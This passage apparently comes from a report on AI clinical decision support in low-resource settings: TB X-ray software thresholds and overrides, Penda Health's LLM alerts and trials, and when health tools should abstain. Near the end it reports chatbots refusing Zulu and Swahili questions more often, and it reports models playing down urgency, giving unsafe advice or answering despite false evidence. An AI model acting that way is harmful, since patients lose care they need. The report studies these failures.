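Disagreement in the other direction was not recorded. When an X-ray scored above the threshold but looked normal to the radiologist, the form still asked for findings. One radiologist admitted to ticking the abnormality that the software had marked "even though I don't agree". The records would then show the radiologist and the software in agreement. An extra box labelled "Software flagged this X-ray. It looks normal to me." could fix this.

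Staff had more influence over the threshold than over any single X-ray, but they did not fully control it. Carnimeo and colleagues report that the team consulted staff before changing the threshold, and that staff grew more confident in the software when they saw the monitoring data and knew the threshold could be changed. Staff at first resisted a less sensitive threshold, but accepted it after seeing how few cases it would miss. Both threshold changes reduced testing. The programme also bought two more Xpert machines and hired technicians to run them, which is another way to address complaints that too few people get tested.

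Some staff were comfortable with missing a few cases because, they argued, a person with tuberculosis will keep having symptoms and come back. This is normal clinical reasoning, but it is less reassuring in a district where people move away for work, and someone with untreated tuberculosis can infect others before returning.

### What happened when Vietnamese physicians could overrule the software

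Physicians in Vietnam could overrule the software's score, as the Manila staff member wanted to do. *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis* (Innes, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) reports on 24,945 X-rays from district health facilities between April and December 2022. A physician and the qXR software both read every X-ray. The software flagged scores of 0.60 or more, but the physician could decide whether to order an Xpert test regardless of the score.

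These are the results over the nine months, added up from the quarterly figures:

| Who flagged the X-ray | X-rays | Xpert results | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician and software | 1,545 | 1,337 | 387 (28.9%) |
| Physician only | 736 | 720 | 10 (1.4%) |
| Software only | 2,105 | None | Unknown |

When physicians referred people whom the software had cleared, they found one case for every 72 tests. That yield is low, though not much worse than the one in 57 found in Manila between thresholds of 28 and 32. It is unclear how much the physicians' suspicion added, because almost no one else whom the software had cleared took the test. The yield was slightly below the share of confirmed tuberculosis among everyone who had an X-ray (397 of 24,945, or 1.6%), which suggests that their suspicion added little. But if only 0.2% of the other people whom the software had cleared had tuberculosis,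 the physicians were choosing people at much higher risk.

The bottom row matters most for judging overrides, but it has no test results. Physicians rejected 2,105 of the software's 3,650 flags, or 58%, and none of those people got an Xpert test. If 1.4% of them had tuberculosis, the physicians missed about 29 cases and avoided more than 2,000 unnecessary tests. If 10% did, they missed about 210 cases, more than half as many as the programme found. Both percentages are guesses, and the data can't rule out either.

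Innes and colleagues think the physicians probably missed cases. Over the nine months, physicians came to agree with the software more often, and confirmed cases rose from 858 to 2,112 per 100,000 X-rays. This fits their view but is weak evidence, because the programme also grew from five facilities to eight and there was no comparison group. The physicians could also see the software's result, so their agreement may partly have been deference. Some rejections must have been right, since the researchers mention that the software could mistake an object lying over the chest for disease.

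Testing a random tenth of the rejected flags would have taken about 210 tests, or roughly one per working day across all the facilities. The programme used more than three times as many tests on X-rays that only the physician had flagged. Without testing a sample of rejected flags, a programme can't learn how often its staff are wrong to refuse a test, because it only has results for the tests they requested. Managers who looked only at those results would conclude that physicians should stop adding referrals, even though wrongly turning down referrals may have done more harm.

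### Sites without a radiologist

Many programmes have no physician on site to disagree with the software's score. Stop TB Partnership's *Artificial intelligence-powered computer-aided detection (CAD) software* reports that one project used portable X-ray units and CAD to screen over 430,000 people in seven countries between late 2021 and late 2023, and found almost 14,000 with tuberculosis. Such sites will probably become more common as the software gets cheaper. In July 2026, CHAI announced agreements with two manufacturers that cut the yearly price per X-ray unit from $7,000–$12,000 to less than $3,000.

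Okoye and colleagues describe a programme of this kind that held 93 outreach sessions in rural Nigeria in 2023 and 2024. Each team had a radiographer, a local tuberculosis supervisor, a coordinator who linked patients to care and several helpers, but no radiologist. The software ran offline and gave results in about three minutes. Anyone with a qXR score of at least 0.5, or with symptoms, was meant to get an Xpert test.

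The threshold of 0.5 was the manufacturer's default, and the programme chose it partly to save on Xpert cartridges. An earlier study with the same equipment in north-east Nigeria had found that a threshold of 0.5 would detect 89.4% of confirmed cases with 435 tests, whereas 0.3 would take 738 tests. The operators had no say in the threshold, and unlike in Manila, the programme didn't adjust it to its own results.

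The programme had a radiologist review the X-ray and the patient's history online if the software flagged signs of tuberculosis but the Xpert test was negative or the person couldn't produce sputum. Of the 9,585 people screened, 204 had tuberculosis confirmed by Xpert. Radiologists and clinicians diagnosed another 199, almost half of all diagnoses, despite a negative or missing laboratory result. No laboratory test confirmed those 199 diagnoses, so some may have been wrong. As in Manila, nobody reviewed X-rays on which the software had found nothing.

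Remote readers depend on the images they receive. Radiologists in the Nigerian programme that Useni and colleagues studied complained of blurred images and stray marks. They couldn't repeat an X-ray or ask for another angle, and one radiologist sent back images too poor to report on.

The radiographer can contest a score by retaking the X-ray while the patient is still there. She may not be able to tell whether a shadow is tuberculosis, but she can see that a patient moved or didn't breathe in fully, and staff in Manila said that a shallow breath tends to raise the score falsely. Retakes hold up the queue, though, and the radiographers in Useni and colleagues' study screened about 93 people a day. She can also check the patient's age. WHO's recommendation for CAD starts at 15, but Nigeria's national programme allows it from four, and Okoye and colleagues' programme screened children from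 six. A staff member in Manila said that the software doesn't seem to pick up the swollen lymph nodes typical of tuberculosis in children, so a low score is a poor reason to send a seven-year-old home.

A referral also helps only if the patient can act on it. In Okoye and colleagues' programme, 95% of people with confirmed tuberculosis started treatment, which was available at local clinics. The software also flagged possible heart disease or chronic lung disease in 2,367 people, and the programme referred all of them to large hospitals. Specialists there had agreed to see them without the usual queue, but the programme didn't pay for treatment, and only 12% completed the referral.

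## What happened when clinic staff were given alerts they could dismiss?

At Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, clinical officers can dismiss any alert their software raises. Officers wrote better notes when the alerts were on, and physicians who read the notes found fewer errors. But a randomised trial found no clear benefit to patients. When officers rejected a serious alert outright, the alert's advice was sound about nine times out of ten.

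### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software, AI Consult, works in the background of the clinics' electronic medical record. The officer fills in one part of the record, such as the clinical notes, tests or diagnosis. When the officer moves on to the next part, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, an LLM made by OpenAI. The model's instructions summarise local guidelines and give examples of good responses. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, usually within a few seconds. If the officer changes the record, the software checks it again.

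| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the officer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing, but she can open it |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A pop-up | Acknowledge it, then change the plan or leave it |

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how a yellow alert helped Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, detect a heart defect in a four-month-old boy. He had a fever and a stuffy nose, and she thought he had a cold. The alert recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. Like the rewritten pneumonia alert, this alert directed her to a sign she could check herself. She finds the software's recommendations helpful about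 half the time and says they are seldom wrong.

Penda's first version, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but that officers who felt confident about a case often didn't ask for advice. Officers who are confident but wrong most need a second opinion, so the second version checks every visit.

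### Ticks, false alarms and timing

In an early design, the software showed nothing when there was no alert, and officers sat waiting in case one was still coming. The green tick solved this problem by showing them that they could carry on.

False alarms, which lead to alert fatigue, were harder to fix. Penda found several causes, some only after officers had started using the software with patients.

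| Problem | Penda's remedy |
|---|---|
| Closing a red alert triggered a check of the next, half-written section, which could raise another red alert | Closing an alert no longer triggers a check |
| Red alerts appeared for small gaps in the patient's history | A more lenient threshold for history, while missing vital signs stay red |
| The software asked for tests the clinics didn't have | New instructions that describe what the clinics can do |
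| Responses slowed down when many officers were working | Faster code, with an average response under three seconds |

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) also describes software that flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, although Penda doesn't routinely take them. Most of the fixes were changes to the model's instructions and examples. Officers gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks, and to 4–7% after that. But even at the end of the first study, 35% of visits started with a red alert in at least one section, or nearly two visits an hour for an officer who saw five patients an hour.

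Timing mattered as much as accuracy. Penda first considered checking the record when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan, and taking it back in front of the patient was awkward. ASHAs also worried about telling families different things at different times. Checking too early doesn't work either, because the software flags things the officer was about to type. Penda settled on checking each time the officer leaves a section. Some officers were used to writing their notes after the visit, so a patient could already have the wrong medicine when the alert appeared. Penda had to coach them to write during the visit.

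### Fewer errors on paper

In the first study, Penda gave the alerts to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the group sizes in their paper add up to 39,579, so the total may contain a typo. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the alerts, checked the records of 5,666 visits for errors. The table shows results from March onwards, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the software. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

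| Type of error | Without alerts | With alerts | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are useful reductions, although about half of the visits with alerts still had a treatment error. OpenAI, which sells the model, funded the study, employed several of its authors and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Those physicians didn't know which group each visit was in, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have biased their ratings. A bigger source of uncertainty is that two physicians who read the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

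The physicians also saw only what the officers had typed. History-taking, which improved most, depends heavily on how much an officer writes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with alerts and 490 without, so some of the improvement may be better note-writing. In Kano, Abaluck and colleagues found much less benefit when physicians examined the patients themselves.

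Visits also took longer with the alerts, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without them. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the alert group and 4.3% of those in the group without alerts were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients responded.

The physicians' ratings also show how well the colours indicated errors. This table gives the share of visits with an error, by the last colour the software assigned to each section.

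| Section | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For history, diagnosis and treatment, red visits had the most errors and green visits the fewest, but for tests the colour gave no indication of errors. A green tick means only that the software found no problem, and a third of the visits with a green result for treatment had a treatment error. Nobody seems to have measured whether officers check their work less after seeing a green tick.

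### No clear benefit to patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of what happened to patients, which followed almost at once. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 of them to use AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. It measured whether treatment failed within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

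Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher (0.55 to 1.08).

The raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects because the trial randomised officers, not patients, so some clinics had far more patients in one group than the other. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the tool's group will have more failures even if the tool helps. An invented example with two clinics shows how.

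| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 20 of 500 (4.0%) | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 35 of 2,000 (1.8%) | 49 of 2,000 (2.5%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse in the total, because three-quarters of its patients were at the clinic that saw sicker people. The trial's analysis adjusts for the clinic and the officer, which makes the adjusted figure the better estimate and probably explains why it differs from the raw count. But a result that depends this much on adjustment deserves some caution, and even the adjusted figure is compatible with no effect. Michigan Public reports the 23% decrease without mentioning that the raw number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

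The trial was too small to show whether the alerts reduced treatment failures. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A reduction of five per 1,000 would be well worth four cents a patient.

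The trial's other results were mixed. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. But the tool made no clear difference to whether patients got the right antibiotics, or to how officers managed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, more than the model cost to run. Visits lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits in the first study may have been temporary.

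Alastair Denniston, another co-author, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that AI can fit safely into real clinical work. The paper is more cautious, reporting that none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths seemed to result from the tool but that the trial could not rule out rare harms. Penda regularly audits its officers' work, so alerts may have less to improve there than at a clinic without such checks.

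### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged 91.8% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The paper's flow diagram shows how the officers responded to good and bad advice.

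| Physicians' view of the advice | Alerts | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Officers at least partly followed 78% of the sound advice (the top two rows) and 60% of the unsound advice (the bottom two). That gives a discernment of 18 points, better than the 3.8 points in Kano, although the two studies measured different things. Because only 42 alerts were unsound, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points. Officers fully followed 20% of the sound advice and 21% of the unsound, so there was no discernment if only full compliance counts.

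Clinic staff outright rejected 17 unsound pieces of advice and 206 sound ones, or about 12 sound ones for every unsound one. By the break-even test for overrides, rejecting alerts at these rates helps only if fewer than 64% of the alerts are sound, but 96% were sound, excluding neutral alerts.

This probably exaggerates the harm. Advice can be safe and appropriate without being necessary, and an officer who ignores unnecessary advice does not harm the patient. Njeri described the alerts as rarely wrong but helpful only half the time, which fits these numbers well.

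The physicians were harsh on the officers. They judged the officer's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases:

| Officer's response | Cases | Judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 (8%) |

Officers partly followed the advice in 487 of the 716 unjustified responses, so the total doesn't show that they wrongly dismiss most alerts. One alert can contain several recommendations. In an example from OpenAI, a patient with tonsillitis also had signs of anaemia in a blood test. The software's advice was to reconsider the diagnosis, look for the cause, consider iron tests and include the anaemia in the plan. The officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses, which was arguably the main point, but a strict reviewer could still count the advice as only partly followed.

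The physicians may also have defined a justified response as one that agreed with sound advice. Officers fully followed 180 sound alerts, and the physicians judged full compliance justified 180 times, though the matching totals don't prove that these were the same cases. Whatever standard the physicians used, an officer's decision would look unjustified to someone reading the record if she had a good reason for it but didn't type it.

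The earlier, on-demand version had produced a more alarming result. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found that 115 of 1,469 responses from July to September 2024 contained potentially harmful advice. Of these, 67 (58%) were at least partly reflected in the officer's final notes, whereas officers acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly failed to flag a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer who had chosen the wrong drug, and kept it after the model's response supported that choice, would count as having adopted harmful advice without changing anything. The higher adoption rate therefore doesn't show that officers preferred harmful advice.

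### The "left in red" rate

The software rechecks the record after every change, so Penda could measure what it called the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one section was still red. For comparison, the software ran silently for officers without alerts and logged the colours it would have shown.

At the start of the first study, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing officers the alerts seemed to make little difference. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good and concluded that officers were ignoring sound advice. In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the officer saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably and the software did not record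 acknowledgements.

Penda then told each officer her rate and which tenth of her colleagues she ranked in. Colleagues who used the tool well gave the others weekly coaching. The rate fell to 20% among officers with alerts and stayed near 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% in the following weeks. The rankings may have helped, but Penda had also made the software faster and improved its instructions, so nobody can say how much of the change the rankings caused.

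Under this measure, a justified override looks the same as neglect. An officer who reads the alert, re-examines the patient and rightly keeps her plan leaves the visit in red, just like one who closes the pop-up unread. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a high rate could mean that officers didn't see the alerts, didn't read them or decided against them. But an officer's rank doesn't show which happened.

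Their own data suggest that many unresolved alerts did not reflect bad care. In 54% of visits left in red for diagnosis, the reviewing physicians found no diagnostic error. Visits left in red for tests were no more likely to contain an error than other visits. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. If that alert stayed red, the officer's rate got worse even though the officer had recorded a sensible reason.

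By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the officers with alerts had a rate of zero. Either they never got a bad red alert, or they changed the record every time a red alert appeared. Some of those changes could have been extra words that cleared the alert without any change in care. The officers with the highest rates got worse late in the study. Korom and colleagues suggest that these officers had lost interest, which is plausible, but some may have had good reasons to disagree with the alerts.

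The ranking can be misleading. Suppose three officers each get 100 red alerts, of which 96 are correct and four are wrong.

| Officer | Sound alerts rejected | Unsound alerts rejected | Left in red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 96 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| B | 6 of 96 | 4 of 4 | 10% |
| C | 10 of 96 | 0 of 4 | 10% |

Officer A ranks first although she followed all four pieces of bad advice. B and C get the same score, but B caught every error and C caught none.

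A fairer measure would first record whether the alert appeared and whether the officer opened it. It would then separate officers who changed the plan, officers who checked again and kept it, and officers who agreed but couldn't follow the advice because the drug was out of stock or the patient had left. Giving officers a quick way to record their reason would make this possible. Physicians would also review a random sample of alerts, including those that officers followed, because reviewing only rejected alerts would miss cases where an officer followed bad advice.

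Penda could then report the share of sound alerts that officers acted on and the share of unsound alerts that they rejected. The second figure would be useless for ranking individuals. A typical officer had about 395 visits during the eleven-week study. If 40% of those visits produced a red alert and 4% of those alerts were unsound, she would have seen only six or seven unsound alerts. Penda would have to pool the results across officers, which would also make the figures less threatening to individual officers.

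### What a newer model would change

GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. Penda chose it partly because it was fast, and built AI Consult so that another model could replace GPT-4o. A current model would almost certainly give fewer unsafe recommendations and detect more of the errors that got a green tick. The trial's odds ratio is therefore a poor guide to what the same system would achieve today.

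Better advice might also get more attention. Officers told Obong'o and colleagues that the first version sometimes suggested drugs unavailable in Kenya and once classed a cough syrup as an antibiotic. These mistakes gave officers a reason to discount its other advice.

A newer model wouldn't fix an alert that arrives after the patient has left with the medicine, or a performance measure that counts every disagreement as a failure.

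Rejections would also be correct less often. Suppose only 1% of red alerts were unsound and officers kept rejecting each kind at the same rate as in the trial. Out of 1,000 red alerts, they would reject about four unsound ones and 222 sound ones, or about 55 sound alerts for every unsound one instead of 12.

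## When should the tool decline to answer, and what should it say then?

A tool should decline to answer when a wrong answer would probably do more harm than passing the case to someone else. It should then give the worker a reason and a next step she can take where she is, because the person who would normally take over may be hours away.

### Four reasons for a missing answer

A blank screen kept Penda's officers waiting, but on a home visit it can do more harm, because a sick child may stay at home if the CHW takes it to mean that nothing is wrong.

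Vota points out that a software error, a broken phone and a lost connection can look the same to a health worker, but each needs a different response. Eight of the ASHAs interviewed in Uttar Pradesh in 2020 said they wouldn't know what to do if the app stopped working. Here are untested examples of what an app could show.

| What happened | Message | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The case is out of scope | "This app is not for babies under 2 months. It has not assessed this baby." | Follow the printed protocol for newborns or call the nurse |
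| The input is unusable | "This photo is too dark to read. The eye may or may not be healthy." | Retake it once in better light, then send it to a specialist |
| The model is too unsure | "The app cannot tell whether this child needs referral." | Check for danger signs and call the nurse |
| The device or network has failed | "No connection. The app has not assessed this child." | Use the printed protocol now, without waiting for the app |

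Workers must not be able to mistake any of these messages for an all-clear. Developers have to store the "no connection" message on the phone, together with the nurse's number and the danger signs, because the phone can't download them offline.

Limits on scope need an exception for emergencies. *SIM-UT* (2026), a method for testing health chatbots with simulated users, covers a South African chatbot about hearing and an Indian one about breathing problems. It warns that an emergency can come up in an otherwise routine conversation. If a preschool teacher tells the hearing chatbot that a child is having a seizure, "I can only answer questions about hearing" is a dangerous reply, even though seizures are outside its scope.

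### When passing the case on is worth the cost

Let *p* be the chance that the tool's answer is wrong, *C* the harm that a wrong answer would do, and *K* the cost of passing the case on, including the journey, the delay and the nurse's time. The tool should answer only if

*pC* < *K*, which is the same as *p* < *K*/*C*.

Suppose a "no referral" result from the fever app has a 10% chance of being wrong for a particular child. The penalties below are in invented points.

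| Situation | Harm of a wrong answer (*C*) | Cost of passing on (*K*) | Answer if the chance of error is below | Best choice at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse answers the phone | 100 | 2 | 2% | Pass on |
| Health centre in the village | 100 | 5 | 5% | Pass on |
| Health centre three hours away | 100 | 20 | 20% | Answer |
| Three hours away, and the child could die overnight | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | Pass on |

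When the health centre is far away, referral is harder on the family, so the tool should answer more often. But distance can also make a wrong answer more dangerous, because a child who deteriorates at midnight is still three hours from help. For a mild rash, the difficulty of the trip matters more than the danger of a wrong answer, but the reverse is true for possible severe malaria.

Under the same rule, the app should need much more certainty to show "no referral" than to show "refer", because *C* is much larger for "no referral". If the health centre is the only place to pass the case, the patient has to travel there whether the app abstains or shows "refer".

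So far, this assumes that the next person gets the answer right. If she is wrong with probability *q*, the expected loss from passing the case on is *K* + *qC*, and the tool should answer when *p* < *K*/*C* + *q*. The GPs in the Rwandan exercise were right about 73% of the time, so *q* was about 27%. Even a free phone call to such a GP would be worthwhile only when the tool had more than a 27% chance of being wrong. A clinician who examines the child should do better than one who answers a written question, so the case for a visit is stronger than the case for a call.

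### Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

The rule depends on the chance of error in each case, and models are not good at estimating it. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Some versions of the questions added an option to abstain, and others removed facts needed to find the right answer. Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement.

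Adding the option to abstain helped, so a developer should list "I can't tell from this information" among the permitted answers. However, adding the option generally raised the models' measured uncertainty far more than removing crucial facts did. This is a problem for triage, where the missing fact may be that the child has stopped drinking. These results come from old models and from exam questions, which are tidier than home visits. A programme can run its own test by deleting a danger sign from a few hundred real cases and counting how often the tool still answers.

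Many health chatbots look up passages in approved guidelines before they answer, and they could decline to answer when they find no good match. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) tested this idea on an offline Android assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The software's matching score separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones with an accuracy of 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the strictest cut-off, the software discarded three-quarters of the passages that were specific enough to answer the question, and most of the passages it kept were not specific enough.

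The wording of a question can also cause a poor match. When Ren asked how to treat a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the assistant named suitable drugs. When the question used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the assistant found a definition and a student exercise, and its answer named no drug. The right passage was in its library both times. A worker who gets a vague answer should therefore reword the question once before concluding that the tool can't help.

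### Photos and X-rays that the software can't read

The best-known field study of unusable inputs comes from Thailand, which had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photos to a specialist, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's software was meant to return them in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the software at 11 clinics.

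MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the eye images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones, but nurses often photographed dozens of patients an hour in bad light. Since people have two eyes, the share of patients with at least one rejected photo was probably higher.

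When the software rejected patients' photos, clinics told those patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Some nurses believed that the photos showed no disease and that the trip was unnecessary, but they couldn't act on that judgement. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing photos so that the software would accept them.

The clinics also had network trouble. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that her clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. The slow uploads and the dark photos needed separate fixes.

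*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the researchers had eye specialists review the rejected photos alongside the patients' medical records, and the clinics stopped referring these patients automatically. In terms of the cost rule, this made *K* much smaller, because the clinics sent the photo to a specialist instead of sending the patient. The software still rejected poor images, but its caution was less of a burden on patients. Google reports that the model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings.

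Tuberculosis software also fails to return a result often enough to matter. In *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested one such product in 13 Chinese township health centres. Of 4,010 X-rays, 305 (7.6%) failed to import into the software. Among the rest, the software flagged 92% of the people whose X-rays experts judged to show active tuberculosis. If tuberculosis was equally common among the 305, and the centres had sent them all home, that share would have fallen to about 85%.

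Retrying the import, then doing a sputum test if it failed again, would have been safer. Giving the failed X-rays to the local radiologists, who recognised only 33% of the cases, would not have helped much.

*Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gelaw, Kik and colleagues, 2023) tested three products on X-rays from 2,812 migrants bound for the United States. CAD4TB returned an empty or negative score for 207 of them, while the other two products scored every image. Radiologists had already removed 20 cases based on the X-rays, so people and the other products could apparently read the 207. The version of CAD4TB is old, and a newer one may fail less often.

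When the software cannot assess an X-ray, a negative score is more dangerous than an empty one. If a programme's computer only checks whether the score is below the threshold, it will treat −1 as a very healthy X-ray, and the person will be sent home. The system should reject any score outside the valid range and show the operator that the software has not assessed the image.

Accuracy studies often leave out images without a result, as both of these did. A programme should count these images separately, by cause. If 8% of X-rays fail at one site and 1% at another, the first site may simply have a faulty cable.

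### When ASHABot didn't know

ASHABot is the best-documented attempt to have people answer the questions that a health chatbot can't. When an ASHA asks a question, the software searches a collection of government guidelines and ASHA handbooks, and GPT-4 writes an answer from the results. If the collection doesn't contain the answer, the bot replies "I don't know" and forwards the question to several of the ANMs who supervise ASHAs. Once at least three of them agree, the bot combines their replies and sends the result to the ASHA. Doctors can then approve the answer for the collection, so the bot should be able to answer that question next time.

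Before the launch, the non-profit running the project gathered 197 questions that ASHAs often asked, and the bot couldn't answer 76 of them until the team added more documents to its collection. In a pilot with 374 questions, it replied "I don't know" 75 times, mostly because of errors in transcription or translation. For example, it translated "ASHA" as "hope", the word's meaning in Hindi. Many of these cases involved unusable input and didn't call for a nurse's knowledge.

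*ASHABot* reports that, in the field, the bot replied "I don't know" to 264 of 1,612 clinical questions (16.4%). The nurses reached a consensus on 19 of the 264. Those answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHAs had usually found the answer another way.

The nurses had little reason to take part. The bot sent the 15 ANMs 6,915 prompts, or about 26 for every question it couldn't answer, and nobody paid them for replying. Some feared that colleagues would judge them for not knowing, so they ignored questions rather than admit they didn't know the answer. Others couldn't answer because the question left out something essential, such as whether a dose was for the mother or the newborn, and the system gave them no way to ask.

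Three nurses had to agree on each answer, a rule meant to prevent mistakes, and as a result most questions went unanswered. For an urgent question, a single nurse on duty who answers the phone would be far more useful than a consensus two days later. Less urgent questions could still go to a group, ideally with a way for nurses to ask for more detail or pass the question to a doctor. Volume would still be a problem, because at the same rate of use, a million ASHAs would send the nurses more than 120,000 unanswered questions a day.

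Several ASHAs managed without the nurses' replies. When the bot couldn't answer one ASHA's question about accidentally giving infants too much iron syrup, she asked a community health officer, who reassured her that an extra drop or two would do no harm. Others checked a handbook, relied on what they already knew or, if they had only been curious, dropped the question.

The "I don't know" replies also made the ASHAs trust the bot more, because they felt it either gave correct information or admitted it couldn't. This justifies some extra trust, but ASHAs could trust the bot too much, since one that abstains on 16% of questions can still be wrong about some of the other 84%.

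### Chatbots that refuse too much or too little

Outright refusals of medical questions are now rare. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 0.06% and o4-mini 0.03%, while Gemini-3-Flash never refused. But 14 of GPT-4o's roughly 16 refusals were in two African languages, Zulu and Swahili. It refused 2% of the questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English.

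Low refusal rates can also mean that models answer when they shouldn't. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models false medical evidence and found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers. The false evidence often misled the models, and they answered even potentially hazardous questions.

Real conversations show the same problem. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examines 15,555 health conversations collected from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Another LLM rated about one in five as high-risk. The share was 33–48% for questions about symptoms or the care of a particular condition, and 8–12% for general health information. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found that in 56, ChatGPT had failed to refer the user to a professional or had played down the urgency. In one, it advised a parent against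 tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease.

Newer models did not clearly do better. The high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although the newest model in the data, GPT-5.2, did better in India and Nigeria. The researchers suggest that newer models may refuse less often. The figures show that a low refusal rate is a poor sign of safety, but they don't measure how often a CHW would get dangerous advice, because the participants were paid online workers asking mostly about their own health, and nobody checked what happened to them afterwards.

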